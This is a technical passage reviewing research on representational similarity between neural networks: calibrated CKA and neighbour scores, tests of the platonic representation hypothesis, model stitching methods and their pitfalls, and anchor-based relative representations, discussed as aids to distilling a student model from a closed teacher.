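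Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that each image has the wrong one, and recompute the score, which shows what the same procedure yields when there is no relationship to find. They repeat this many times (200 in their simulations) and take a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For a maximum over layers, they shuffle all layers in the same way and take the maximum again in every repetition.

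Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on the best-fitting rotation, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. A version of CKA that counts only nearby points showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge to shared neighbourhoods. They note that the platonic hypothesis implies this one, but not the reverse.

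A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some similarity, and two models may have a calibrated CKA well above zero even if it doesn't grow with scale. For distillation, the level of similarity matters more than the trend, since an engineer works with one student and one teacher.

### A gallery of 15 million

The neighbour score also has a weakness, because an item's neighbours depend on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, and any two reasonable models will find it. With a million images, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make.

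Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the 1,024 queries and enlarging the gallery, the collection from which each query's neighbours are drawn. When the gallery grew from its original size to 15 million pairs, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. When they instead set k to 1 per cent of the gallery, the score hardly changed. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so they conclude that the original experiment measured agreement on broad categories. On this reading, the neighbourhoods that remained after the calibration by Gröger and colleagues are broad categories too.

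Captions of about 500 words, written by another AI model, raised the scores but did not stop them from falling. Koepke and colleagues also extended the trend to newer language models. When they ranked the models by benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, agreement with the vision model levelled off for the stronger ones. Agreement partly kept rising when they used tests closer to next-word prediction. A current closed teacher is at the strong end of the range, where the extrapolation is weakest.

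The controls matter more for distillation than the main result, because the student and teacher usually both process text. The OpenLLaMA language models with 3 and 13 billion parameters agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of queries at every gallery size. Two sizes of one vision model agreed on 35 to 45 per cent. Two vision models from different families agreed less often, but their score was still much more stable than the image-text score.

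The OpenLLaMA pair is a favourable case, since it is one design at two sizes. Koepke and colleagues compared different families using another measure, the rank correlation between two models' lists of distances between inputs. Six language models reading the same long captions reached 0.94 to 0.98 on distances within a single category of image. With Wikipedia's original short captions, a pair from different families reached only 0.75, and they attribute the lower score to the captions. Language models therefore seem to agree quite closely when the text contains enough information. However, these scores compare one averaged vector per caption, at whichever layers matched best. Hidden-state training compares states token by token, and averaging may hide disagreements at individual tokens.

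### Whether calibration can remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues reply to both papers, arguing that the studies reach different conclusions because they test for different degrees of agreement. The platonic hypothesis is that models agree on all distances, but the neighbour score used to support it tests for something much weaker.

One objection to the calibration is that it takes the maximum over layers. The chance level of the neighbour score is the same for every pair of layers, but the chance level of CKA is highest where the effective dimension is highest, which need not be where the models agree most. After shuffling, the layers with the highest chance level largely determine the threshold. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model has a best CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.30. Calibration gives (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.44 for the small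 model and (0.55 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.36 for the larger one, reversing their order.

For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that this calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from each model's hidden states alone, without comparing models. When they fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend with language-model size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

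The shuffling procedure is still a sound test of whether two models share anything, since it applies the same search to data with no relationship. However, the calibrated values are unreliable for ranking models of different sizes. A version of CKA with a correction for chance built into its formula avoids this problem because it averages zero under shuffling at every layer.

The two sides disagree less about the larger gallery than it sounds. Increasing the gallery from 1,024 to 15 million inputs with k fixed at 10 means looking at the nearest one in 1.5 million instead of the nearest one in a hundred. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale, and Koepke and colleagues make much the same point by calling the original measurement coarse. The change of scale can't be the whole explanation, because pairs within one modality went through the same change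 and kept most of their agreement, so images and text do seem to differ in their fine structure.

### Untrained language models

If representations converge as models learn, trained language models should be more alike than untrained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the reverse. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from eight families, and compared the hidden states at the last token of each question. The average CKA over the 91 pairs of models was 0.612. With random weights in place of the trained ones, it was 0.864. The neighbour score, here with k = 5, was 0.435 for trained models and 0.592 for untrained ones. (Their study also includes two models of about 70 billion parameters, but not in this comparison.)

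Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from the transformer architecture, and that training drives models apart from a common starting point. The first conclusion is partly right. Untrained models are more similar than chance can explain, since the chance level of the neighbour score is 5/799, or 0.006. They have learned nothing about the world, so the similarity presumably comes from the text itself. Random weights give each token its own random vector, and random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. The layers then mix the vectors of the tokens in a question, so two questions with many tokens in common should end up with similar states in any such network. The questions came from four benchmarks, which probably differ enough in format and vocabulary to form four groups.

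If this explanation holds, the score for untrained networks measures how similar the questions are in wording, and both networks receive that wording as input without having to learn anything. A raw CKA of 0.8 between two language models is then no evidence that they have learned the same things. But the comparison doesn't show that training makes models share less knowledge. Training may replace agreement about wording with a smaller amount of agreement about meaning, and only agreement about meaning would help a student.

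The size of the gap also depends on the layers. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, both above the untrained baseline of 0.864. They also split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. An average of 0.612 over such a range is a poor guide to the similarity of any one layer, which matters because an engineer would match particular layers.

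One of their baselines looks like an artefact. They report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. But an effective dimension is never below 1, so with 800 inputs even unrelated states should average at least 1/799, or 0.00125. One would expect 0.000 if the states did not vary at all, which would happen if every question ended with the same token, because a state at this layer depends only on the token at its own position. In that case the zero is not evidence about vocabularies and can't serve as a baseline for convergence.

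### From a score to a map

Suppose an engineer finds a CKA of 0.9 between a student and a closed teacher. Computing that score requires both models' hidden states for the same inputs, so it doesn't spare the engineer from collecting paired states. It also doesn't provide a matrix for converting one model's states into the other's, because both scores compare relations between inputs without fitting a map between the models.

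The score is also a poor guide to how well a map would fit. Multiplying the second coordinate of each of model 1's four points by 10 gives a version that a linear map relates exactly to the original. Yet the CKA between the two versions is 0.71, and the car changes from the cat's farthest point to its nearest. A score can also be high when no affine map fits exactly. Suppose model A places three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and model B places them at 0, 1 and 10. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1. But an affine map that matches the first two inputs sends the third to 3, not 10.

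Shi and colleagues prove that training can produce differences of this second kind. In a small theoretical model, two networks that learn from the same data with different contrastive objectives end up agreeing on the order of all distances, and therefore on all neighbours, but the distances themselves stay different however much data the networks get. Shared neighbourhoods are the best-supported part of the hypothesis, but they don't establish whether there is a linear map that is easy to fit.

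A high CKA may reflect only a small part of the representation. Koepke and colleagues broke down the agreement between a vision model and a language model by direction of variation. The three largest directions held 27 per cent of one model's variance and 31 per cent of the other's, but contributed 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. Adding all the remaining directions changed CKA by only about 0.01, but lowered the rank correlation of distances from 0.75 to 0.55. Each model arranges inputs consistently along these remaining directions, so they are not noise. A student could therefore score well by matching a teacher along a few large directions, yet lack what makes the teacher better.

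Usama and Chang provide some evidence on this from language models. They grouped questions by which of the two models in a pair had answered correctly. CKA averaged 0.897 where both were right, 0.935 where only one was right, and 0.959 where both were wrong. Distillation is meant for the middle case, where the states looked more alike than they did where both models were right. However, the chance level of CKA rises as the number of inputs falls, so the ordering may partly reflect differences in group size.

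World models, which predict how an environment will change after an action, allow a more direct comparison of similarity with ability. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of transformer on top of seven different image encoders and measured each model's neighbour score against a reference model that planned well. The closest matches, which used larger versions of the reference's own encoder, succeeded in a maze task 72 to 74 per cent of the time, while the reference and a model with an unrelated encoder both reached 100 per cent. The model with a convolutional encoder still had a low neighbour score with the reference after longer training, so the type of network did matter in this setting. Li and colleagues concluded that neighbour scores could not be used to tell whether two models were interchangeable in use, so they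 also stitched pairs of models together and checked whether the combination could still plan.

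## Model stitching: running one network's later layers on another's hidden states

Stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use another network's hidden states, while a similarity score only compares the states. If the later layers still work, the two sets of states are compatible in a practical sense, whatever their CKA.

### Building a stitched network

Take two trained networks, A and B. Keep A's layers up to some depth and B's layers from some depth onwards, and freeze both so that further training can't change them. A small new layer s between them converts A's states into a form that B's later layers can take in. For an input x, the stitched network computes

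B_late( s( A_early(x) ) ).

Training adjusts only s, and B on its own serves as the yardstick. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

penalty = (lowest loss of the stitched network over all allowed layers s) − (loss of B).

In practice, researchers train s on the training set and measure the penalty on the test set. A penalty of zero means that B's later layers do as well on A's states as on B's own, and a negative penalty means they do better on A's. If the loss is the error rate, a penalty of 3 per cent means three more mistakes per hundred inputs.

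The stitching layer s has to be simple, because a flexible one could learn the task by itself and would work with almost any A. Some layer is still needed, because without it two networks that differ only in the order of their units would not fit together. Training B's later layers along with s adds too much flexibility. Bansal and colleagues found that such full retraining can fail to distinguish a trained A from a random one.

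The usual compromise for the stitching layer is an affine map, which applies the same matrix at every position in an image network or to every token in a transformer. Between the 640-dimensional student and the 2,560-dimensional teacher that Guigon and colleagues used, this layer would have about 1.6 million weights, while the teacher has 3.4 billion. To check whether the affine map could produce good results by itself, Bansal and colleagues also stitched using hidden states from an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, which indicates that it could not.

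### Results on image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They wanted to know whether two image networks, A and B, capture the same information despite having different weights. They pointed out that if A's states determine the input, some map from A's states to B's always exists, so the useful test is whether a simple map is enough. They called their stitched convolutional neural networks "Franken-CNNs". They found that some early layers of a network trained on Places, a dataset of scene images, were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier.

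Seven years later, Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks each develop their own internals (the "snowflake" view) or all end up with roughly the same ones (the "Anna Karenina" view). They worked with residual networks (ResNets), a common convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most 3 per cent, and a network trained on labels could be stitched to one trained without them with a penalty of at most 5 per cent. For the same kinds of pairs, CKA varied widely and was sometimes 0 for networks that differed only in their starting weights.

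CKA and stitching can disagree because CKA counts everything in the states. For example, appending 1,000 random numbers to every state lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can ignore them (Bansal et al.). Stitching can also give different results depending on which network supplies the early layers, whereas CKA gives the same score both ways. Bansal et al. improved a weaker network by replacing its early layers with those of a network that was wider or had been trained on more data or for longer.

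In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently stitched pairs of networks with the same design but different starting weights. They used two designs trained on CIFAR-10 and a third trained to recognize 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Their worst stitch, after the first layer of a small ResNet, still reached 80 per cent of B's accuracy. Wider networks stitched better. The loss of accuracy was also surprisingly small for networks trained on different datasets (ImageNet and the celebrity photographs).

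In one experiment, they limited the stitching layer to a few directions of A's space and found that the directions with the most variance were not necessarily those with the most useful information. A map with a small residual could therefore still lose what makes a teacher good, if that information lies in low-variance directions.

These were all image classifiers, and most pairs shared a design. Csiszárik and colleagues credit Bansal and colleagues with stitching a transformer to a residual network, which is closer to the case of an unknown teacher. Researchers have since stitched other kinds of networks, including the world models of Li and colleagues and, as a later section describes, language models. Some now use stitches to build better models. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, combined networks that separate parties had trained on their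 own medical images. Averaging the networks' predictions improved performance on other parties' data but reduced it on each party's own. Averaging their internal states through a well-placed pair of stitches recovered much of that loss.

### Two ways to train the layer

Direct matching fits s so that its output is as close as possible to B's state for the same input. This is the least-squares fit from the first section, and its error is the residual. It needs paired states but no labels, and it uses B's later layers only to test the result afterwards. Task-loss training runs the whole stitched network, compares its answers with the correct labels (or with B's answers), and adjusts s to reduce the errors. It doesn't use B's states, but it needs the weights of B's later layers to compute how each change to s affects the answers.

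Csiszárik and colleagues found that task-loss training gave better accuracy than direct matching. On their ResNets, task-loss training was nearly perfect, whereas direct matching worked well at some layers and very poorly at others. Task-loss training was most stable when it started from the direct-matching solution. At later layers, matching B's states with an orthogonal map gave the same accuracy as using an unrestricted linear map.

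Direct matching can do worse because it penalizes errors that have no effect. Guijt and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If B's state is (−1, 2) and the map gives (−3, 2), the squared error is 4, but after ReLU both become (0, 2).

Task-loss training has the opposite weakness. Suppose B sorts pictures into cats and dogs. Its hidden state for a cat is (1, 0.5) if the animal is on the left and (1, −0.5) if it is on the right. For a dog, the first number is −1 and the second still gives the position. B's later layers use only the first number, z, and give "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.73 for z = 1. A's hidden state is a single number, 1 for any cat and −1 for any dog, so it doesn't encode the animal's position.

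Direct matching sends every cat to (1, 0), the average of B's cat states, and the squared error of 0.25 is a sign that the position is missing. Task-loss training raises the first number, because that raises the probability of the right label and so lowers the loss. If it sends cats to (10, 0), the probability of the cat label is 0.99995, but B never computes such a state, and the squared error is 81.25. With either method, the stitched network labels every picture correctly but can't tell left from right.

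### Late layers in early places

Real networks behave somewhat like this. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, from every block of layers in A to every block in B. A layer in A fitted nearly every layer in B at an earlier relative depth, not just the one or two at a similar depth that they had expected. States from three quarters of the way through A, for example, worked as input to layers a quarter of the way through B. Stitching from early layers into late ones generally worked less well.

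They offer two explanations. A's late layers may keep more detail about the picture than researchers usually assume, or at least keep the class, which is all the stitch has to pass on. Alternatively, the stitch may produce states that B never computes itself but that still lead to the right answer. To test this, they measured how far the stitched states and the output of a directly matched layer each were from B's own states. The states from task-trained stitches were usually farther away, but not by enough to settle the question.

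In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found clearer evidence. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and began with a basic test of whether each similarity method could identify matching layers. Within one network, a method should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Across two networks of the same design, it should rate a layer as most similar to the one at the same depth. The table gives the percentage of layers that each method identified correctly. Direct matching appears twice, scored once by its residual and once by the accuracy of the stitched network.

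| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Direct matching, residual | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Task-loss training, accuracy | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task-loss training often failed to match a layer with itself, even though training started from a direct match, which in that case is the identity. For each layer, Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector to separate B's normal states from those it computes for unrelated pictures. The detector could also separate most task-trained stitched states from B's normal ones, often perfectly. Directly matched states looked normal wherever accuracy was high. The two explanations from Hernandez and colleagues are therefore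 compatible. Late layers retain the class, and the trained stitch turns the class into an unusual state that makes B's later layers give the right answer.

The table's last column matters when a closed teacher's states come from an unknown depth. Between two transformers of identical design, choosing the layer with the smallest residual found the corresponding layer only a quarter of the time. Many of the misses may have been neighbouring layers, which would matter little, but the percentages do not separate near misses from distant ones. The transformers were also tiny, with states of 192 numbers, and classified small images.

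### Colours, noise and birdsong

Direct matching compares the two networks' states, whereas task-loss training can succeed even when A and B have learned different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrate this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digit images, using one colour for each digit from 0 to 9, so that a network could identify the digit from either its shape or the colour. They trained one network to rely on shape and another to rely on colour, then stitched the colour network's early layers into the shape network's later layers. At every depth, the stitched network was more accurate on these images than the shape network alone.

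Because the colour network's states might still have contained some trace of the shape, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, using only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The stitched network was 100 per cent accurate, compared with 99 per cent for the digit network on digits. Finally, they replaced A with random noise. They drew one random vector for each class, scattered points around it, and fed these points through the stitch into B's later layers. When B was a classifier trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the noise was only 4 to 5 per cent with the stitch before the first or second block of layers, but 97 per cent before the third and 100 per cent from there on. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 76 per cent.

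The proposed explanation is that each class forms a tight cluster. An affine map can then move each cluster to a region that B's later layers assign to the desired class, whatever the clusters represent. Scattering the points more widely reduced accuracy.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments with colour patches and noise depart from normal practice, because the stitch is trained and tested on a task that B never learned. Someone who stitches two networks trained on the same data might dismiss the experiments for that reason. The experiment with coloured digits is harder to dismiss, because its images contain both cues and the stitch has to produce the same answers as B.

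Their most striking example is weaker evidence. A network trained on ImageNet photographs was stitched into one trained to recognize birds by their song. The combined network sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88 per cent accuracy, but only when the stitch came just before the birdsong network's final matrix. There, the stitch and the matrix together are just a linear classifier on the ImageNet network's states, so we learn little about birdsong from the result. At earlier positions, accuracy was between 15 and 76 per cent, below the 78 per cent that the birdsong network reached on its own task.

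Smith and colleagues also question the use of stitching to rank networks. Stitching the colour network into the shape network raised accuracy, but at some layers so did the reverse, so a gain in accuracy does not show which network has better features. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy on the coloured digits. The stitching layer must therefore add something of its own, which complicates the finding that early layers from better-trained networks improve weaker ones.

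Researchers also disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss training suitable for showing that two networks are incompatible, because it is a lenient test that networks can still fail. Smith and colleagues reply, in effect, that a failure may only mean that training did not find a good map. Trying several starting points and training settings before accepting a failure could reconcile the two views.

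### Two stricter tests

One remedy is to test whether A and B are insensitive to the same changes in a picture. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) start with a training picture x and a picture of random noise. They adjust the noise until A's state for it, at the layer where the stitch begins, nearly matches A's state for x. They then train the stitch to reproduce B's response to the adjusted noise, and test it on ordinary pictures.

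If B relies on the same cues as A, it will respond to the adjusted noise much as it responds to x, and the stitch will learn a useful map. But if A is the colour network and B is a shape network, the adjusted noise for a red picture of a zero could be a red picture with no digit in it. B's response to that picture has nothing to do with zeros, so the stitch learns the wrong map and fails the test.

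Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four versions of A into B, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The four versions were B itself, a copy with different starting weights, a network first trained without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, even the network that relied on the pixel agreed closely with B at deep layers, whether they used direct matching or the task loss. With the new method, that network's agreement quickly fell to chance, and agreement decreased across the four versions in the order listed. Direct matching alone therefore does not fully solve the problem, because colour and shape can be so closely correlated in the data that one predicts the other.

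They also trained a stitch on the adjusted pictures using the original labels instead of B's responses. It performed much like an ordinary stitch, so the adjusted pictures had kept the class information. Still, no independent measure of true similarity exists to check the method against, and they tested it only on image classifiers. Adapting it to language models may be difficult, because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

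The other remedy is to exchange only part of a state. In *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025), each network gets its own rotation, which separates the part of its state that affects behaviour from the rest. Let Q_A and Q_B be the rotations and let D select the part that matters. For one input to A and another to B, the new state for B is

h_new = Q_B⁻¹ ( (I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ),

where I leaves a state unchanged. B keeps everything that doesn't affect its behaviour and receives the rest from A. If the two networks represent the task in the same way, B should now behave as A's input requires. Grant trains the rotations on swaps from A to B, from B to A and within each network, and reports the result for the worst direction. One rotation per network also saves work. Comparing ten networks in both directions takes ten matrices instead of the 90 that ordinary stitching needs.

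The difference shows up in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. Grant trained them to count the objects in a sequence and then write out the same number of tokens. An ordinary stitch worked almost perfectly with a matrix of rank 2, while swapping needed about four dimensions. The stitch can use parts of A's state that don't affect A's own behaviour. Because it replaces B's whole state, it also needs only one working state for each outcome and doesn't have to reproduce the normal variation among B's states. CKA can also be misleading. By that measure, a recurrent network and a transformer trained on this task seemed to have similar states, but swaps between them mostly failed because the transformer recounts the objects at every step instead of storing the count.

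Swapping in both directions requires running both networks on altered states, which a closed teacher's owner would have to allow. Grant has a variant, designed with brain recordings in mind, for networks whose states one can record but not change. The training target is a recorded state from another input that calls for the same behaviour, instead of the closed network's behaviour itself. In the counting networks, this carried information into the closed network better than an ordinary stitch or a map fitted only to recorded states, but confirming that it worked still required access to the closed network.

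### A student stitched to a teacher

If an engineer stitches a student's early layers into a teacher's later layers and the result matches the teacher's accuracy on a benchmark, the student's states contain what the teacher's later layers need for that benchmark, and an affine map can extract it. The student's states may still differ from the teacher's, even after the best affine map. In the cat and dog example, A's states were enough to name the animal but useless for locating it, and a teacher's states presumably contain many details like location that a benchmark never tests.

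How much a successful stitch proves depends on the benchmark. Naming one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits of information per input, and choosing among four answers takes at most two. Predicting next-token probabilities on varied text is more demanding because it depends on many details of the preceding text. A stitch that preserves a language model's next-token predictions is therefore stronger evidence than one that preserves its score on a multiple-choice test, though neither rules out unusual hidden states.

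An outsider can't run a closed teacher's later layers on the student's hidden states, because only the owner has those layers. If the owner releases the teacher's hidden states, direct matching is still possible, and so is stitching in the opposite direction, from the teacher's states into the student's later layers. If the stitched model outperforms the student, the student's later layers can already use what the teacher computes, and the weakness is mainly in its early layers. This result shows the engineer which layers to train, but the training is still necessary because the stitched model needs the teacher for every input.

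## Maps built from a few shared examples or from none

Direct matching needs paired states, and task-loss training needs the weights of the later layers. Two other lines of work try to reduce these requirements. One describes every input by its similarity to a few hundred shared inputs, which avoids fitting a map. The other translates between two models that have no inputs in common. Both rely on an assumption about geometry in place of the missing data.

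### Describing a state by its anchors

Moschella and colleagues choose a set of shared inputs, the anchors, and run both models on them. They then replace each hidden state h with its cosines to the anchors' states a₁, …, a_m:

r(h) = ( cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a_m) ).

The relative representation of an input is the list of cosines between the input's vector and each anchor's vector, where the anchors are examples shared across models. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The list has one entry per anchor whatever the model's dimension, and each entry refers to the same anchor in every model.

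In the first toy example, model A had the states (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and model B had (0,2), (−2,0) and (−2,2). If the first two inputs are the anchors, the third state in A has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each anchor. In B, the dot product of (−2,2) with each anchor is 4 and the lengths are 2.83 and 2, which again gives 0.71. The third input therefore has the coordinates (0.71, 0.71) in both models, and computing them doesn't require knowing that B is a rotated and doubled copy of A.

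Anchors are paired states, so the method still requires the teacher's states for a set of known texts. Telling all directions apart takes as many independent anchors as the space has dimensions. With only the first anchor, for example, A's states (1,1) and (1,−1) would both become 0.71.

Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on FastText and Word2Vec, two older models that give each English word a single vector. They compared about 20,000 words using 300 random anchors. The average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same word was 0.01 before the conversion and 0.86 after it. When they took a word's converted vector from one model and searched for the closest one in the other, the same word usually came first. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other.

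The same test gave weaker results on images. With 500 anchors, the descriptions of a CIFAR-10 picture from a small and a larger vision transformer had an average cosine of 0.97, but the mean reciprocal rank was only 0.27 to 0.30. Pictures in the same class probably have very similar descriptions, so a high cosine is easy to reach and does not identify the picture.

Random anchors did about as well as anchors chosen to cover the space evenly. With frozen image encoders, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors.

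### Stitching without a stitching layer

Moschella and colleagues stitch two models this way by training a classifier or decoder on A's relative representations, then feeding it B's. They call this zero-shot stitching because they train nothing specifically for that pair.

With autoencoders, they combined the encoder from one training run with the decoder from another. The middle layer had 500 dimensions, and they used 500 anchors. Averaged over four image collections, the swap raised the reconstruction error of ordinary autoencoders from 1.58 to 100.56, and that of autoencoders trained on relative representations from 2.78 to 8.16. The swap still nearly tripled the error of the relative version, which was somewhat worse than the ordinary one even without the swap.

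The text experiments used four pretrained encoders of the same dimension, two versions of BERT plus ELECTRA and RoBERTa. Each encoder represented a text as one vector, the last-layer state of a special token at the start. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

| Task | Ordinary states, same encoder | Ordinary states, swapped encoder | Relative, same encoder | Relative, swapped encoder |
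|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type (6 classes) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Encyclopedia topic (14 classes) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Positive or negative review | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Star rating (5 classes) | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

The swapped scores are far higher than those for ordinary states, but they vary a lot. On the encyclopedia task the standard deviation was 21 points. On the five-way star rating, the most fine-grained review task, the score fell by almost a third in the swap.

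Images show the same pattern. With 20 classes, a classifier trained on a larger vision transformer scored 92 with that encoder and 84 with a smaller one. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the scores were 79 and 48, and predicting the next token requires even finer distinctions.

The anchors do not have to resemble the task data. Moschella and colleagues trained a review classifier on an English model and applied it to Spanish, French and Japanese models, using as anchors 768 Wikipedia sentences available in all four languages. The classifier scored 90 on English, 79 on Spanish, 70 on French and 66 on Japanese. Without anchors, the scores on the other three languages were between 44 and 54. This is convenient for a closed teacher because any few hundred sentences that both models can process might work as anchors.

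### Back to the target's coordinates

Zero-shot stitching needs later layers that were trained to take cosines as input. The later layers of an existing language model take ordinary hidden states, so using them requires converting the cosines back into coordinates. Maiorca's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, presents this inversion as a link between methods that use a common description and methods that translate directly from one space to another.

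Each cosine gives one linear equation. Scaled to length 1, B's anchors are (0,1) and (−1,0). A unit vector y whose cosine with each anchor is 0.71 must satisfy y₂ = 0.71 and −y₁ = 0.71, so y = (−0.71, 0.71). This is the direction of B's true state (−2,2), but the cosines don't determine its length. Guessing a length of 2, the same as the anchors', gives (−1.41, 1.41), which is too short.

In general, let the rows of P be the source model's anchors and the rows of Q the target's, all scaled to length 1. For a source state h of length 1, the cosines are Ph, and the best-fitting target vector is Q⁺Ph, where Q⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Q (the matrix that gives the least-squares solution). Using the anchors is therefore the same as multiplying by one matrix, Q⁺P. This linear map is built from paired states and is exact only if the angles are the same in both models.

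It also needs at least as many independent anchors as the target has dimensions, which is 2,560 for the Gemma teacher that Guigon and colleagues used. With 300 anchors, the result can only lie in the 300-dimensional subspace they span.

Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that the approach can be extended to cases where there are very few anchors, by searching for more, or where the type of transformation between the spaces is unknown. Searching for anchors relies even more on the assumption that the two spaces have the same shape.

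Distillation could avoid the inversion, because a student can train on the anchor descriptions directly. Moschella and colleagues suggest this after an experiment with about 2,000 networks that classify scientific papers in a citation graph. Networks were more accurate when their relative representations were closer to those of a good reference network. Measuring this closeness requires no labels, and training can increase it.

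The advantage is that no projector can compensate for the student's errors. In the earlier example with a fourth input, the student gave that input the state (1, 0), the same state as the first input, while the teacher gave it (0, −2). The student's cosines with the two anchors are (1, 0) and the teacher's are (−1, 0). Only a change in the student's states can remove this difference.

But training on cosines also penalizes harmless differences between the two spaces. If the teacher's space were a stretched copy of the student's, a projector could undo the stretch immediately, while a student trained on cosines would have to learn the stretch.

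### When the angles do not match

Shifting the states changes the cosines, as noted in the first section, and so does stretching them along one direction. Multiplying the first coordinate of A's states by 3 gives (3,0), (0,1) and (3,1), which changes the third input's description from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.95, 0.32). Adding (2,0) to every original state instead changes it to (0.95, 0.99).

Cosines also ignore vector length, which may carry information, and they are unreliable for vectors near zero. For example, adding an error of (0, 0.01) to the state (0.01, 0) rotates it by 45 degrees.

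These cases are not rare in language models. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that transformer states tend to form a cone pointing away from the origin and spread unevenly across directions. The entries that Elhage and colleagues discussed, which are up to 20 times larger than the rest, would have a similar effect because they dominate every cosine.

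Svendsen and colleagues replace the cosine with a whitened inner product,

s(h, a) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the model's average state and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how far the states spread in each direction and how the entries vary together. Subtracting μ removes a shift, and Σ⁻¹ divides out the spread. If a second model's states are Mh + c for some invertible matrix M, then its average state is Mμ + c and its covariance is MΣMᵀ. Substituting these into the formula makes M and c cancel, so the score is the same in both models for every invertible affine map.

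This invariance is meaningless if there are too few inputs. If the mean and covariance come only from the three toy inputs, the whitened product of any two different inputs is −1 in model A, model B and any other model that places the three inputs in a plane but not on one line. All these models would seem to agree, just as a map can fit any two independent pairs perfectly. The method therefore needs many more inputs than dimensions. Svendsen and colleagues also blend the covariance with 15 per cent of one that is equal in every direction, which keeps the inverse stable but makes the invariance approximate.

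They also replace single-input anchors with weighted averages of a larger support set of shared inputs, using the same weights in every model. Averaging cancels some of the peculiarities of individual states. Training chooses the weights so that the anchors cover the space and point in different directions. In one version, it also brings different models' descriptions of the same input closer together. The weights stay the same for a new model, so adding one requires only its states for the support inputs.

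A classifier trained on a vision transformer's states and applied to a convolutional network's states scored 78.6 with 300 learned anchors and 56.7 with random anchors and cosines. A classifier trained on the convolutional network's own states scored 81.6. When a classifier trained on an English model was applied to French reviews, learned anchors raised its score from 68.6 to 92.0, close to the 93.8 of a classifier trained in French.

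The gains required both changes. Whitened products with random anchors were often less accurate than plain cosines, and learned anchors did little for cosines.

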